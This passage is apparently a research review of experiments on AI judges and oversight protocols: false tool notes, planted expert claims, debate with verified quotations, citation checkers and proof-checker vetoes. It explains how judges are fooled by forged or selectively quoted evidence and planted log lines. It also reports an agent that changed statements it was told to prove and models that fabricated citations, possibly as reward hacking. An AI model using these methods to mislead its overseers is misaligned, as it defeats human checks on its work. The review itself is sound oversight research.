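One false line raised Gemini's false acceptance rate on these faults from 4% to 96%. The four judges together missed 77 faults under the "in force" line, and raised no objection at all to 75 of them. A lookup in the damaged index catches 24 of the full set of 48 faults. GPT-5.5 and Claude each caught 33, while Gemini caught 25 and Gemma 23, about as many as the lookup.

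A second random deletion gave the same pattern. With each of the 36 affected faults counted once, the catch rate fell by 81 percentage points for Gemini, 61 each for GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and 31 for Claude. The ranking of the judges is less certain. In a pilot with other deletions, Claude still caught 10 of the 11 faults it had caught from the texts.

It was reasonable for the judges to rely on the index. They had no indication that it had gaps, and where it was right, it prevented mistakes. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of the 48 decoys without the index and to none with it. But anyone who can delete an entry can easily mislead a judge that relies on the index this way. The truth was also unusually easy to see from the texts, since 33 of the 48 pairs had nearly identical titles. On the other 15 pairs, Claude caught only seven faults from the texts alone, and Gemma caught two.

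### False assurances and false alarms

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether false reassurance does more harm than a false accusation. They asked models to audit C and C++ functions with a known security flaw, along with the repaired versions, and gave them notes from a code-analysis program for each function. The flawed versions lacked a safety check, and Liu and Gao wrote false notes saying it was present. For the repaired versions, they wrote false notes saying the check was missing. A model could refute either kind of note by reading the function. Because any note draws attention to the place it mentions, they compared each false note with true notes about the same operations.

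The model deepseek-chat found 64% of the flaws when given false assurances and 75% when given true notes. In four of seven other models, false assurances lowered the share of flaws found by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations. They helped deepseek-chat, which cleared 79% of repaired functions with the false alarm and 67% with true notes. The alarm directed its attention to the operation in question, where it found the check.

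Accuracy alone can hide this difference, because an alarm can hardly push a model that already calls nearly every function vulnerable. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

- Assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)
- Alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)
- Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

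They settled on this hypothesis before testing the seven additional models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The mean asymmetry was 16 points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 24.

This may be because deepseek-chat could usually detect a false assurance but often did not check for one unless asked. By a conservative count, it disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers and the false assurance in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each note separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

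Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found the opposite bias. On four of five sets of tasks, judges were more easily persuaded to reject good work than to accept bad work. The judges had tools to inspect an AI agent's finished work, such as by running code or querying a database. The researchers then added one sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and was confident that it met all the requirements, or that it left some unmet. The sentence always contradicted the judge's earlier verdict, and it overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived but still failed the work.

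The wording may explain the contrast. Liu and Gao's alarms named an operation, so the judge could refute them with a single check, but to refute a claim that "some" requirements are unmet, it has to check them all.

Part of the 40% may also be noise. Brown and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts without the sentence and of three with it, and counted reversals only where the majority without it was right. On a borderline case where each verdict has a 60% chance of being right, a second majority of three would be wrong 35% of the time even with no sentence added. Liu and Gao rejected a measure like this one after harmless changes to the prompt produced similar reversal rates.

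Even so, in 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then openly deferred to the expert. The sentence had about half as much effect when it appeared in the log of the agent's work as when it appeared in the judge's instructions. This matters for planted evidence because a dishonest agent writes the log but normally not the instructions.

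### Earlier scores, altered laws and labels

Judges also follow signals that come with no reasons. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 meant acceptance. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, drawn at random from below 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 on average, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points.

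A low score leads the judge to reject good work, but an earlier verdict can also lead it to leave a mistake uncorrected. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 222 commercial messages that another model had misclassified. GPT-4.1 classified 22% of them correctly when it did not see the wrong labels and 11% when it did. Of 167 other messages that it classified correctly unaided, it switched 17 (10%) to the wrong label it was shown. The prompts with an earlier score or label also contained an attempt number, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the score or label.

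A model given an altered source may have only its own knowledge to check it against. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws repeal, correct or extend one another. The models answered the questions themselves instead of judging someone else's answers. They saw no documents, the true documents, or versions with altered details, such as dates, scope and the relations between laws. The altered versions pointed towards a wrong answer without stating it, and the prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with results on medical questions for comparison.

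| Model | Law: no document | Law: true | Law: altered | Medicine: no document | Medicine: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 18.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 18.8 |

Guessing among the four options in law would score 25%, so three of these models did worse than chance with the altered documents. Gemini must have gotten many questions wrong that it answered correctly unaided. Altering only a fifth of the context was enough to lower GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on the legal questions to 35.7%, from 88.4% with the true documents.

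In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) changed only the labels on the texts being judged. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of explanatory answers and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled one text in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first explanatory answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. For stories, GPT-4o's shift was 16 points and Gemini's was 4.

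Labels about the author also affected the judges' choices. GPT-4o chose the first of two explanatory answers 62% of the time when the labels credited it to an expert and the other to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were reversed. Stories gained 16 points with GPT-4o and 22 with Gemini when they were labeled as written by a human instead of an AI. These pairs have no objectively right answer, so the shifts show that labels influenced the judges but can't be used to calculate a false acceptance rate.

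The judges also had to justify each choice briefly. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness and never mentioned the labels, so someone reading the justifications would have had no sign that the labels affected the choices.

A judge can detect a conflict without reporting it. When Shah and colleagues added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the reasons a judge could give, Gemini gave that reason for 14 of the 24 faults with a missing entry, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none.

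### Whether stronger judges resist better

More capable judges are less sensitive to some superficial features. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts, but only 12% to 15% of the more accurate MiniMax judges' verdicts. A measure of bias towards padded answers fell from 0.55 to about 0.13.

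No such trend appears for signals that carry a verdict or a claim. An earlier low score reduced the ratings given by Llama judges by 0.25 points at 3 billion parameters, 0.01 at 8 billion and 0.03 at 70 billion, but it reduced the ratings given by GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model, by 0.41. Brown and colleagues found that susceptibility did not track capability. In the document study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best judges when it had only the texts, but its performance fell the most when the index was wrong.

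Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false legal sources, but they base this mainly on comparisons between model families. Within families, Qwen-3 scored slightly higher with altered laws at 8 billion parameters than at 4 billion (20.3% against 17.7%), and GPT-OSS scored about the same at 20 billion and 120 billion. The results were different in medicine, where both GPT-OSS models still answered more than half the questions correctly with altered material, while Gemini, which scored higher unaided, fell below 19%.

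The results are probably mixed because a judge must be able to check a signal and must then rely on what it finds. Greater ability helps a judge check but may not make it rely on the result. Brown and colleagues' Claude judges were more likely to reverse a correct verdict when they had investigated for longer, though difficult cases could cause both the longer investigations and the reversals.

### Telling the judge to distrust the signal

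The simplest remedy is a warning in the prompt. In the document study, truthfully telling the judges that the index omitted some replacements restored most or all of the lost catches for three of the four judges. But GPT-5.5 again objected to 8 of the 48 decoys and Gemini to 6, as many false alarms as with no index, even though the index was right about every decoy. These two judges seem to have disregarded the index instead of weighing it against the texts.

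Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and other metadata. On one summary that they tested repeatedly, the earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 points without this instruction and by 0.46 with it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. The instruction did work on the commercial messages, where a wrong earlier label cut accuracy from 76% to 68% without it. With the instruction, accuracy was 74% whether or not the label was present.

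Liu and Gao tested such a remedy by rewording the assurances as claims to verify, and deepseek-chat's detection of flaws rose from 64% to 82%. But they had picked this wording as the best of four on those same functions, so the gain may overstate the remedy's effect. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Printing the contradicting line of code next to a false note did not help.

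Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. One call to the model compared each note with the code, and a second call audited the code with the refuted notes listed as refuted. On functions that Liu and Gao had held out for a final test, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did no harm when the notes were true. The rate for qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. Tapwal and colleagues propose a related procedure in which the judge first writes notes on each text, citing passages from the source, and then scores the texts from those notes alone, without changing the notes. They report that this made judges much less sensitive to labels.

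Developers can also withhold the signal from the judge, which Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend for metadata that has no bearing on quality. If the signal is usually informative, withholding it can make the judge miss more flaws. When Liu and Gao removed all assurances, the share of flaws deepseek-chat found fell by 10 percentage points in the cases where the assurances had been true.

### Adding judges

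Model judges tend to fail on the same questions, so a jury helps less than it would if a false signal misled different judges on different questions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* explains the effect of its high correlations between judges by giving each question its own probability of a correct vote. At a correlation of 0.7, close to the MiniMax estimate, most questions then get either nearly all right votes or nearly all wrong ones. Voting can improve accuracy only on the remaining questions, where the judges are more divided. If nine judges with this correlation are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong 19% of the time, instead of the 2% expected from independent votes. Predictions that allowed for correlation were typically within one percentage point of the juries' real accuracy, while those that assumed independence were off by eight or nine.

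Judges from different companies are less alike, but their errors are still too correlated for their votes to count as independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent votes would have reached about 94%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap.

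Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of this gap, although some of the questions are ambiguous even to people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges provide as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree.

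A panel of judges can still do better than any one member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt for checking product data were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed each judge alone. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than giving an existing model a new prompt.

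None of these panels faced planted evidence, but the document study's results give a rough idea of how one would have done. If its four judges had voted on the 24 faults with missing entries, and three votes were needed to reject an answer, they would have caught at least 15 from the texts alone. With the "in force" line, Gemma caught none and Gemini one, so the panel could have caught at most one, fewer than GPT-5.5 or Claude caught alone. A rule that let any single judge reject an answer as outdated would have caught at least nine, but would also have raised false alarms on 4 of the 48 decoys.

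## Experiments in which quotations and citations are checked for the judge

The damaged index misled judges because they could not tell a correct entry from a false one. The best-known debate experiments with an information gap avoided part of this problem by using verified quotations. Judges could still misinterpret a quotation, but they rarely had to wonder whether it was real.

### How verified quotations work

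In the version that Khan and colleagues built, a debate runs as follows:

1. Each debater gets a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (words and word fragments), a question about it and one of two answers to defend. The judge gets the question and both answers but not the story.
2. The debaters write their arguments at the same time and mark any quotation as such.
3. A program strips punctuation and capital letters from the quotation and the story, then searches the story for exactly that run of words.
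4. The program labels the quotation "verified" if it finds a match and "unverified" if it doesn't. It deletes nothing, and it ignores quotations that the debater left unmarked.
5. After three rounds, the judge reads at most 900 words of argument, with instructions to trust only verified quotations, and picks an answer.

This exposes invented quotations and most altered ones, since changing a single word breaks the match, but it doesn't catch selective quotation. Suppose the story contains the line "I never said that Marlow stole the map." A debater can quote "Marlow stole the map", and the program will verify it. The program would also verify those words if a character had spoken them as a lie or, because it ignores punctuation, as a question. Nothing checks the debater's claims about who is speaking, when or why. The strict matching can also hurt an honest debater, whose quotation fails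 if it skips a few words in the middle of a long sentence.

### Debate and consultancy with verified quotations

Michael and colleagues collected their debates in 2023, mostly from members of New York University's debate team. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The judge saw the quotations highlighted in yellow and also listed in story order beside the transcript. Two debaters could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story per round. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or paid a small penalty to hear more. The judge's score was

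log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives each answer 50% and stops at once scores −1.

A few months later, Khan and colleagues used only models as debaters. For each argument in their main results, they sampled 16 candidates from GPT-4-Turbo and used the one scored highest by a model without access to the story (best-of-16 sampling). The table gives the judges' accuracy in both studies, in percent.

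| Debaters or consultants | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |

With model judges, debate closed about 62% of the gap between a judge without help and one who could read the story, and consultancy closed about 13%. The exception is GPT-4 in Michael and colleagues' study, where debate brought no benefit. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. It also repeated itself often, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared.

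Human consultants were much better at deceiving the judge. Their verified quotations revealed 5.8% of the story on average, against 3.5% in human debates, yet their judges were less accurate. The average judge in a human consultancy scored −1.24, worse than a judge would have scored by giving 50% and leaving, while the average in a human debate was −0.89. Michael and colleagues suggest that in a debate, a claim gains credibility when an opponent who knows the story fails to refute it, even if nobody quotes text to support it.

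Consultants mainly misled judges by leaving things out. Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose wrongly. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had not managed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Asking the consultant whether any passage contradicts the answer doesn't solve this. The consultant will say no whether there is no such passage or they are hiding one, so the reply should not change the judge's mind.

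When Khan and colleagues made the arguments more persuasive by selecting from more candidates, judge accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy, widening the gap between the two protocols. Accuracy fell in consultancy because selection helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised a model judge's accuracy by four percentage points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. This would be expected if the judge mostly made the same errors each time in consultancy.

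Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they mostly relied on quotations when deciding. When Khan and colleagues had models debate without quotations, accuracy dropped. Accuracy was higher when debaters could only quote than when they could also argue, which suggests that prose helps the side with the wrong answer. But in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, and in 26% the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

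### Why these results say little about successful fabrication

In both studies, an invented quotation had almost no chance of reaching the judge as genuine, so u, the chance that a forgery goes undetected in the earlier Bayesian example, was close to zero. The accuracies therefore correspond to a single row of the table in that example and can't show how fast accuracy falls as u rises.

The variant without quotations took evidence away from both sides, whereas a successful forgery adds convincing evidence to one, so the variant does not measure how forgery affects the judge. To measure that effect, researchers would have to label a known share of invented quotations as verified and compare false acceptance rates as that share grows.

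If the program wrongly verifies an invented line, the honest debater might not be able to correct the error. The debater can object that the line is not in the story, but the judge can't check, and the only neutral source supports the invented line. Michael and colleagues found that judges usually ruled strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. This habit is useful, but a false label could lead judges to rule against the honest debater instead. No judge in either study faced that situation.

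Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a whole alternative story in which the wrong answer is right. They add that their models had been trained to be honest, so it is unclear how well debate would work with deceptive ones. Labels also help only if the judge heeds them, and model judges sometimes believed quotations labelled "unverified" despite being instructed not to. Researchers still use the basic set-up, in which the debaters read the story and the judge sees only the transcript, for example in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025).

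### When the judge can check only a few claims

The program in these debates checked every marked quotation for the judge. A small experiment from 2026 instead gave the judge a limited number of checks and let it choose what to check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which had the relevant description, debated each question three times, for 318 debates in all. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It could not see the description, but it could ask another copy of Llama 3.3 70B whether the description supported a given statement. That copy could answer only "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

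The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, which is the judge's false acceptance rate.

| Checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates) | 0.0% | – |

For the larger judge, two checks raised the number of lost debates from 6 to 30. This is unlikely to be chance, even though three debates on the same question are not independent. The smaller judge's rise, from 59 to 83, is less certain. The last row, with no losses in 39 debates, is weak evidence that many checks solve the problem. At the error rate without checks, the expected number of losses in that many debates is below one, and at the error rate with five checks, there is a 12% chance of no losses.

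The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without checks and wrong with them. In about 60% of these debates for the larger judge, the judge had checked a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the checking model had marked it false. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the checking model should have answered "not addressed". Instead it answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying.

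In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the check was correct but the judge drew the wrong conclusion from it. The judge had chosen to check a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then took the confirmation as support for that debater's answer. Suppose the arguments have rightly given a judge odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, for the true answer. Confirming an irrelevant statement should not change those odds. If the judge treats the confirmation as evidence that multiplies the odds for the wrong answer by 4, its belief in the true answer falls to 50%.

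A better checker would remove the false replies, but judges would still make poor choices about what to check. In the proofs, a single check is so valuable because an honest opponent names the item to check. Here the judges chose the items themselves, and the debaters had no chance to comment on the result.

### When every citation is genuine

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Cues*, tested judges on arguments that a citation checker cannot fault. In their system, ScamCourt, a prosecutor model argues that a YouTube video is a scam and a defender model argues that it is not. A program marks a text citation as verified if the quoted words appear unbroken in the cited source. For a citation of a video frame, the program checks only that the frame number exists, so a debater could misdescribe the frame and still have the citation marked as verified. The judge receives the marked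 transcript along with the video's frames and text, so there is no information gap between the judge and the debaters.

One test video offers viewers a chance to win a $50 gift card if they like, subscribe and comment. The prosecutor called this a solicitation that trades actions for a reward. The defender replied that these are ordinary social-media requests and that nobody asks for payment or passwords. All 13 citations from the two sides passed the check. The judge correctly decided the video was an ordinary promotion, but the check did not contribute to that decision.

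To measure how well judges resist selected evidence, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write three arguments for the wrong verdict on each of 1,324 videos, using only genuine material. For each video, they kept the argument that most misled a small model, Qwen3-VL 8B. The misled rate is the share of a judge's initially correct verdicts that become wrong after it reads the argument. The table compares judges that read only the misleading opening with judges that read openings and rebuttals from both sides.

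| Judge | Misleading side only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 57.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.5% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained to classify the videos | 12.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained with ScamCourt | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Hearing the other side helped the judges that were easy to mislead and made little difference to the strongest ones. Training Qwen3-VL 8B to classify the videos raised its accuracy from 82.3% to 92.7%, but a one-sided argument then misled it more often.

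The ScamCourt judge's low rates may partly reflect familiarity, because it was trained partly on debates written by the model that wrote the misleading arguments. The citation checker can't explain the low rates, since the misleading arguments cited only real material. Wang and colleagues also tested ScamCourt without the debate and without the training, but these comparisons did not isolate the checker, so its contribution remains unknown.

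### Proof-checker evidence shown to a judge or used as a veto

A proof checker such as Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs written in a formal language, applies a much stricter test than matching words. But it only guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. For instance, Lean will accept a proof of almost any claim about a number that is both below 3 and above 5, because no such number exists to make the claim false.

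In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that looks for such faults. It searches for counterexamples, tests whether the assumptions contradict each other, and drops each assumption to see whether the proof needed it. They ran it on 1,527 formal statements that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to an informal version. Counting only counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, the tool flagged 47 statements as unfaithful, two of which people had labelled faithful. But even counting flags of any kind, it caught only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the rest are true and consistent but don't say what was meant, which can be detected only by comparing them with the informal text.

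Che and colleagues then asked a model judge, Qwen3.5-122B, whether each statement was faithful:

| Use of the tool's evidence | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.5% |
| Added to the judge's prompt | 84.0% |
| Contradictions and counterexamples override the judge | 84.7% |

Adding the evidence to the prompt did not help, mainly because the judge already rejected 40 of the 47 statements with the strongest evidence against them. Using the evidence as a veto changed the other seven verdicts, and five of them then matched the labels. The labels for the other two may be wrong, because both statements are false for n = 0. The judge's false acceptance rate fell from 12.8% to 12.2%. A veto this accurate has almost no side effects, but it can't improve the results much when it applies to so few cases.

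Nobody planted evidence in that test. Che and colleagues came closer to doing so when they asked the same model, acting as an agent, to prove statements they had altered, mostly to make them false. The agent was not allowed to change the statements. A program compared the statement in each returned file with a stored record and checked for the placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a missing proof. In 200 runs, the agent returned 13 files that broke these rules. In one, it had restored the assumption that the researchers had removed, which made the claim different and easier to prove. The program rejected all 13 without having to assess, as a judge would, how convincing they looked.

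### How reliable a citation check is outside a closed text

A program can easily check a quotation against one story because it holds the whole story, but to check whether a cited paper or court case exists, it must search databases that have gaps. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) measured how much these gaps matter. He put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve open-weights models and used software to look up the 40,840 citations from their answers in five databases. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

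The software sorted citations into real, fabricated and unverifiable. On 50 citations that Naboulsi had labelled by hand without seeing its results, it agreed with him on 46%. He had labelled 44 of the 50 as real, so the software must have failed to confirm at least 21 of those. When a language model with web search reviewed everything the software had not confirmed, agreement rose to 96%. A checker that called every citation real would have scored 88%, so the 96% is less impressive than it sounds.

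On a harder sample of 150 citations, with more fabrications, the combined system scored 71.9% and the always-real rule 54.6%, after weighting the sample to match the full set. When the language model overruled the software and declared a citation real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases. The combined system was right in 48 of the 60 cases where it called a citation fabricated.

The worst errors were among the citations that had passed the software's check. Only 12 of 20 citations that it had confirmed as real actually were. About 55% of all citations were real, so passing barely raised the odds, although with 20 cases the true share of passes that were real could be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The language model reviewed only failures, so nobody had rechecked the passes. After Naboulsi had all 6,852 passes at risk of this error re-examined, his estimate of how often models with post-training (the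 training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) fabricated at least one citation when asked for sources rose from 57% to 74%.

The labels come from one person, so their error rate is unknown. The checker also changed partway through the study. The share of citations that the language model called fabricated jumped from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of citations had barely changed. An "unverifiable" verdict often reflected a lack of access to the source rather than a problem with the citation. In the re-examination, the model reported that a website had blocked it in at least 45 of 188 such cases.

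The behaviour of these models shows why a judge who doesn't check is vulnerable, even though the models were not trying to deceive a particular judge. The post-trained models fabricated in 34% of answers when they weren't asked for sources, less than half as often as when they were. Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It rated an assistant's answer above the raw model's in 86% of pairs. That figure fell to 52%, close to chance, when both answers had the same number of citations, so the scorer was mostly rewarding quantity. Naboulsi concludes that reward for well-sourced answers may have caused the fabrication, but that his study can't prove it because he did not vary the reward in training.

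### Information, filter or veto

A check can serve as information, a filter or a veto. When it serves as information, the judge sees the result beside the evidence and decides what to make of it, as with Khan and colleagues' labels. A filter removes evidence that fails the check before the judge sees it. A veto rejects the whole answer if the check fails, whatever the judge thinks.

A made-up example shows the trade-off. Suppose every wrong answer comes with a forged quotation and every right answer with a genuine one. The judge accepts an answer 80% of the time if its quotation looks genuine, 40% if the quotation is labelled "unverified", and 20% if there is no quotation. The check catches 75% of forgeries but fails 10% of genuine quotations.

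| Use of the check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Information | 50% | 76% |
| Filter | 35% | 74% |
| Veto | 20% | 72% |

The remaining 20% of wrong answers get through because a quarter of the forgeries pass the check, and no way of using the check's result can stop those. The check can even make the judge more likely to accept them. If a "verified" label led the judge to accept 95% of the answers that carry it, 24% of wrong answers would get past the veto instead of 20%.

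Giving the judge the results of quotation checks helps only if the judge uses them well. Khan and colleagues' judges sometimes trusted quotations they had been told to ignore, and the Llama judges made more mistakes with a few checks than with none. Filtering out quotations that fail means the judge doesn't have to decide whether to trust them, but it also hides a debater's attempt to cheat, which is good evidence about everything else the debater says. Telling the judge that a quotation failed, without showing its wording, might keep both benefits, but none of these studies tried it.

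A veto is the most effective against forgeries in this example, but the longer a correct answer is, the more likely a veto is to reject it. If the check wrongly fails 2% of genuine citations and one failure is enough to reject an answer, a correct answer with 20 citations has a 33% chance of being rejected. With Naboulsi's database software, which failed to confirm at least 21 of 44 real citations, a veto would reject nearly every well-sourced answer. A veto suits checks in which a failure nearly proves a fault, such as a counterexample or a changed statement. When a failure may only mean that a database is incomplete, it is better treated as a reason to look for the source elsewhere.

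## Experiments in which the judge must weigh the arguments itself

A program can check whether a quotation appears in a story, but it can't tell whether an argument about a physics problem is sound. On physics problems and similar questions, the judge usually faces a capability gap and has to follow the reasoning to work out who is right.

### Nine tasks and six protocols

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues was the first broad test of this situation. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and gave each question one right and one wrong answer. In three sets, an article hidden from the judge contained the answer, and the debaters supplied verified quotations from it. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge and the debaters saw the same material.

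In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the arguments and also served as a judge, along with three weaker models. The judges answered either directly, with or without the article, or after a consultancy or a debate. In the "open" versions of both protocols, the model argued for the answer it would have chosen.

Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task. This is a low bar, since the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. It is harder for debate to beat a judge who answers alone. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though letting the judge read the article helped more. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

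| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Open debate can filter out many wrong answers without raising the judge's accuracy. On these text questions, Gemini chose the right answer 84% of the time. In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to agree with Gemini when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers but also a few more of the right ones. Because Gemini was right so often, rejecting one more percentage point of its right answers cancels the gain from rejecting just over five more percentage points of its wrong ones.

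No program checked what the debaters said on these questions, so they could invent facts or calculations. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the models' training in honesty may have made them poor at defending wrong answers.

### A critic that is free to agree

Two years later, Elasky and colleagues found larger gains with newer models and a different format. In their format, a proposer writes an answer, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic. They also tested both formats without the speeches, so the judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the critic's opening statement.

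The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, and a program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Working alone, the debaters solved 61% to 74% of these tasks and the judges 13% to 65%. A later account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds more than 700 competition mathematics questions. The table gives the judges' macro-F1 scores.

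| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
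| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows: both logic pairings, the larger Qwen pairing on code and mathematics, and gpt-oss on mathematics. In the last of these, the judge did just as well with the answer alone, so debate came out ahead only because the consultant's speeches did harm. The smallest judge did worse on mathematics after a debate than with the answer alone.

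Where debate helped, it mostly helped judges reject wrong answers. With the larger Qwen models, the judge accepted about 61% of wrong programs after a consultancy and 33% after a debate. With gpt-oss, it accepted about 42% after either one. The Opus judge also accepted fewer wrong answers after a debate (47%) than after a consultancy (70%), but it accepted only 41% when it saw the answer alone. It also rejected too many right answers when it saw the answer alone (35%), and debate cut this to about 1%.

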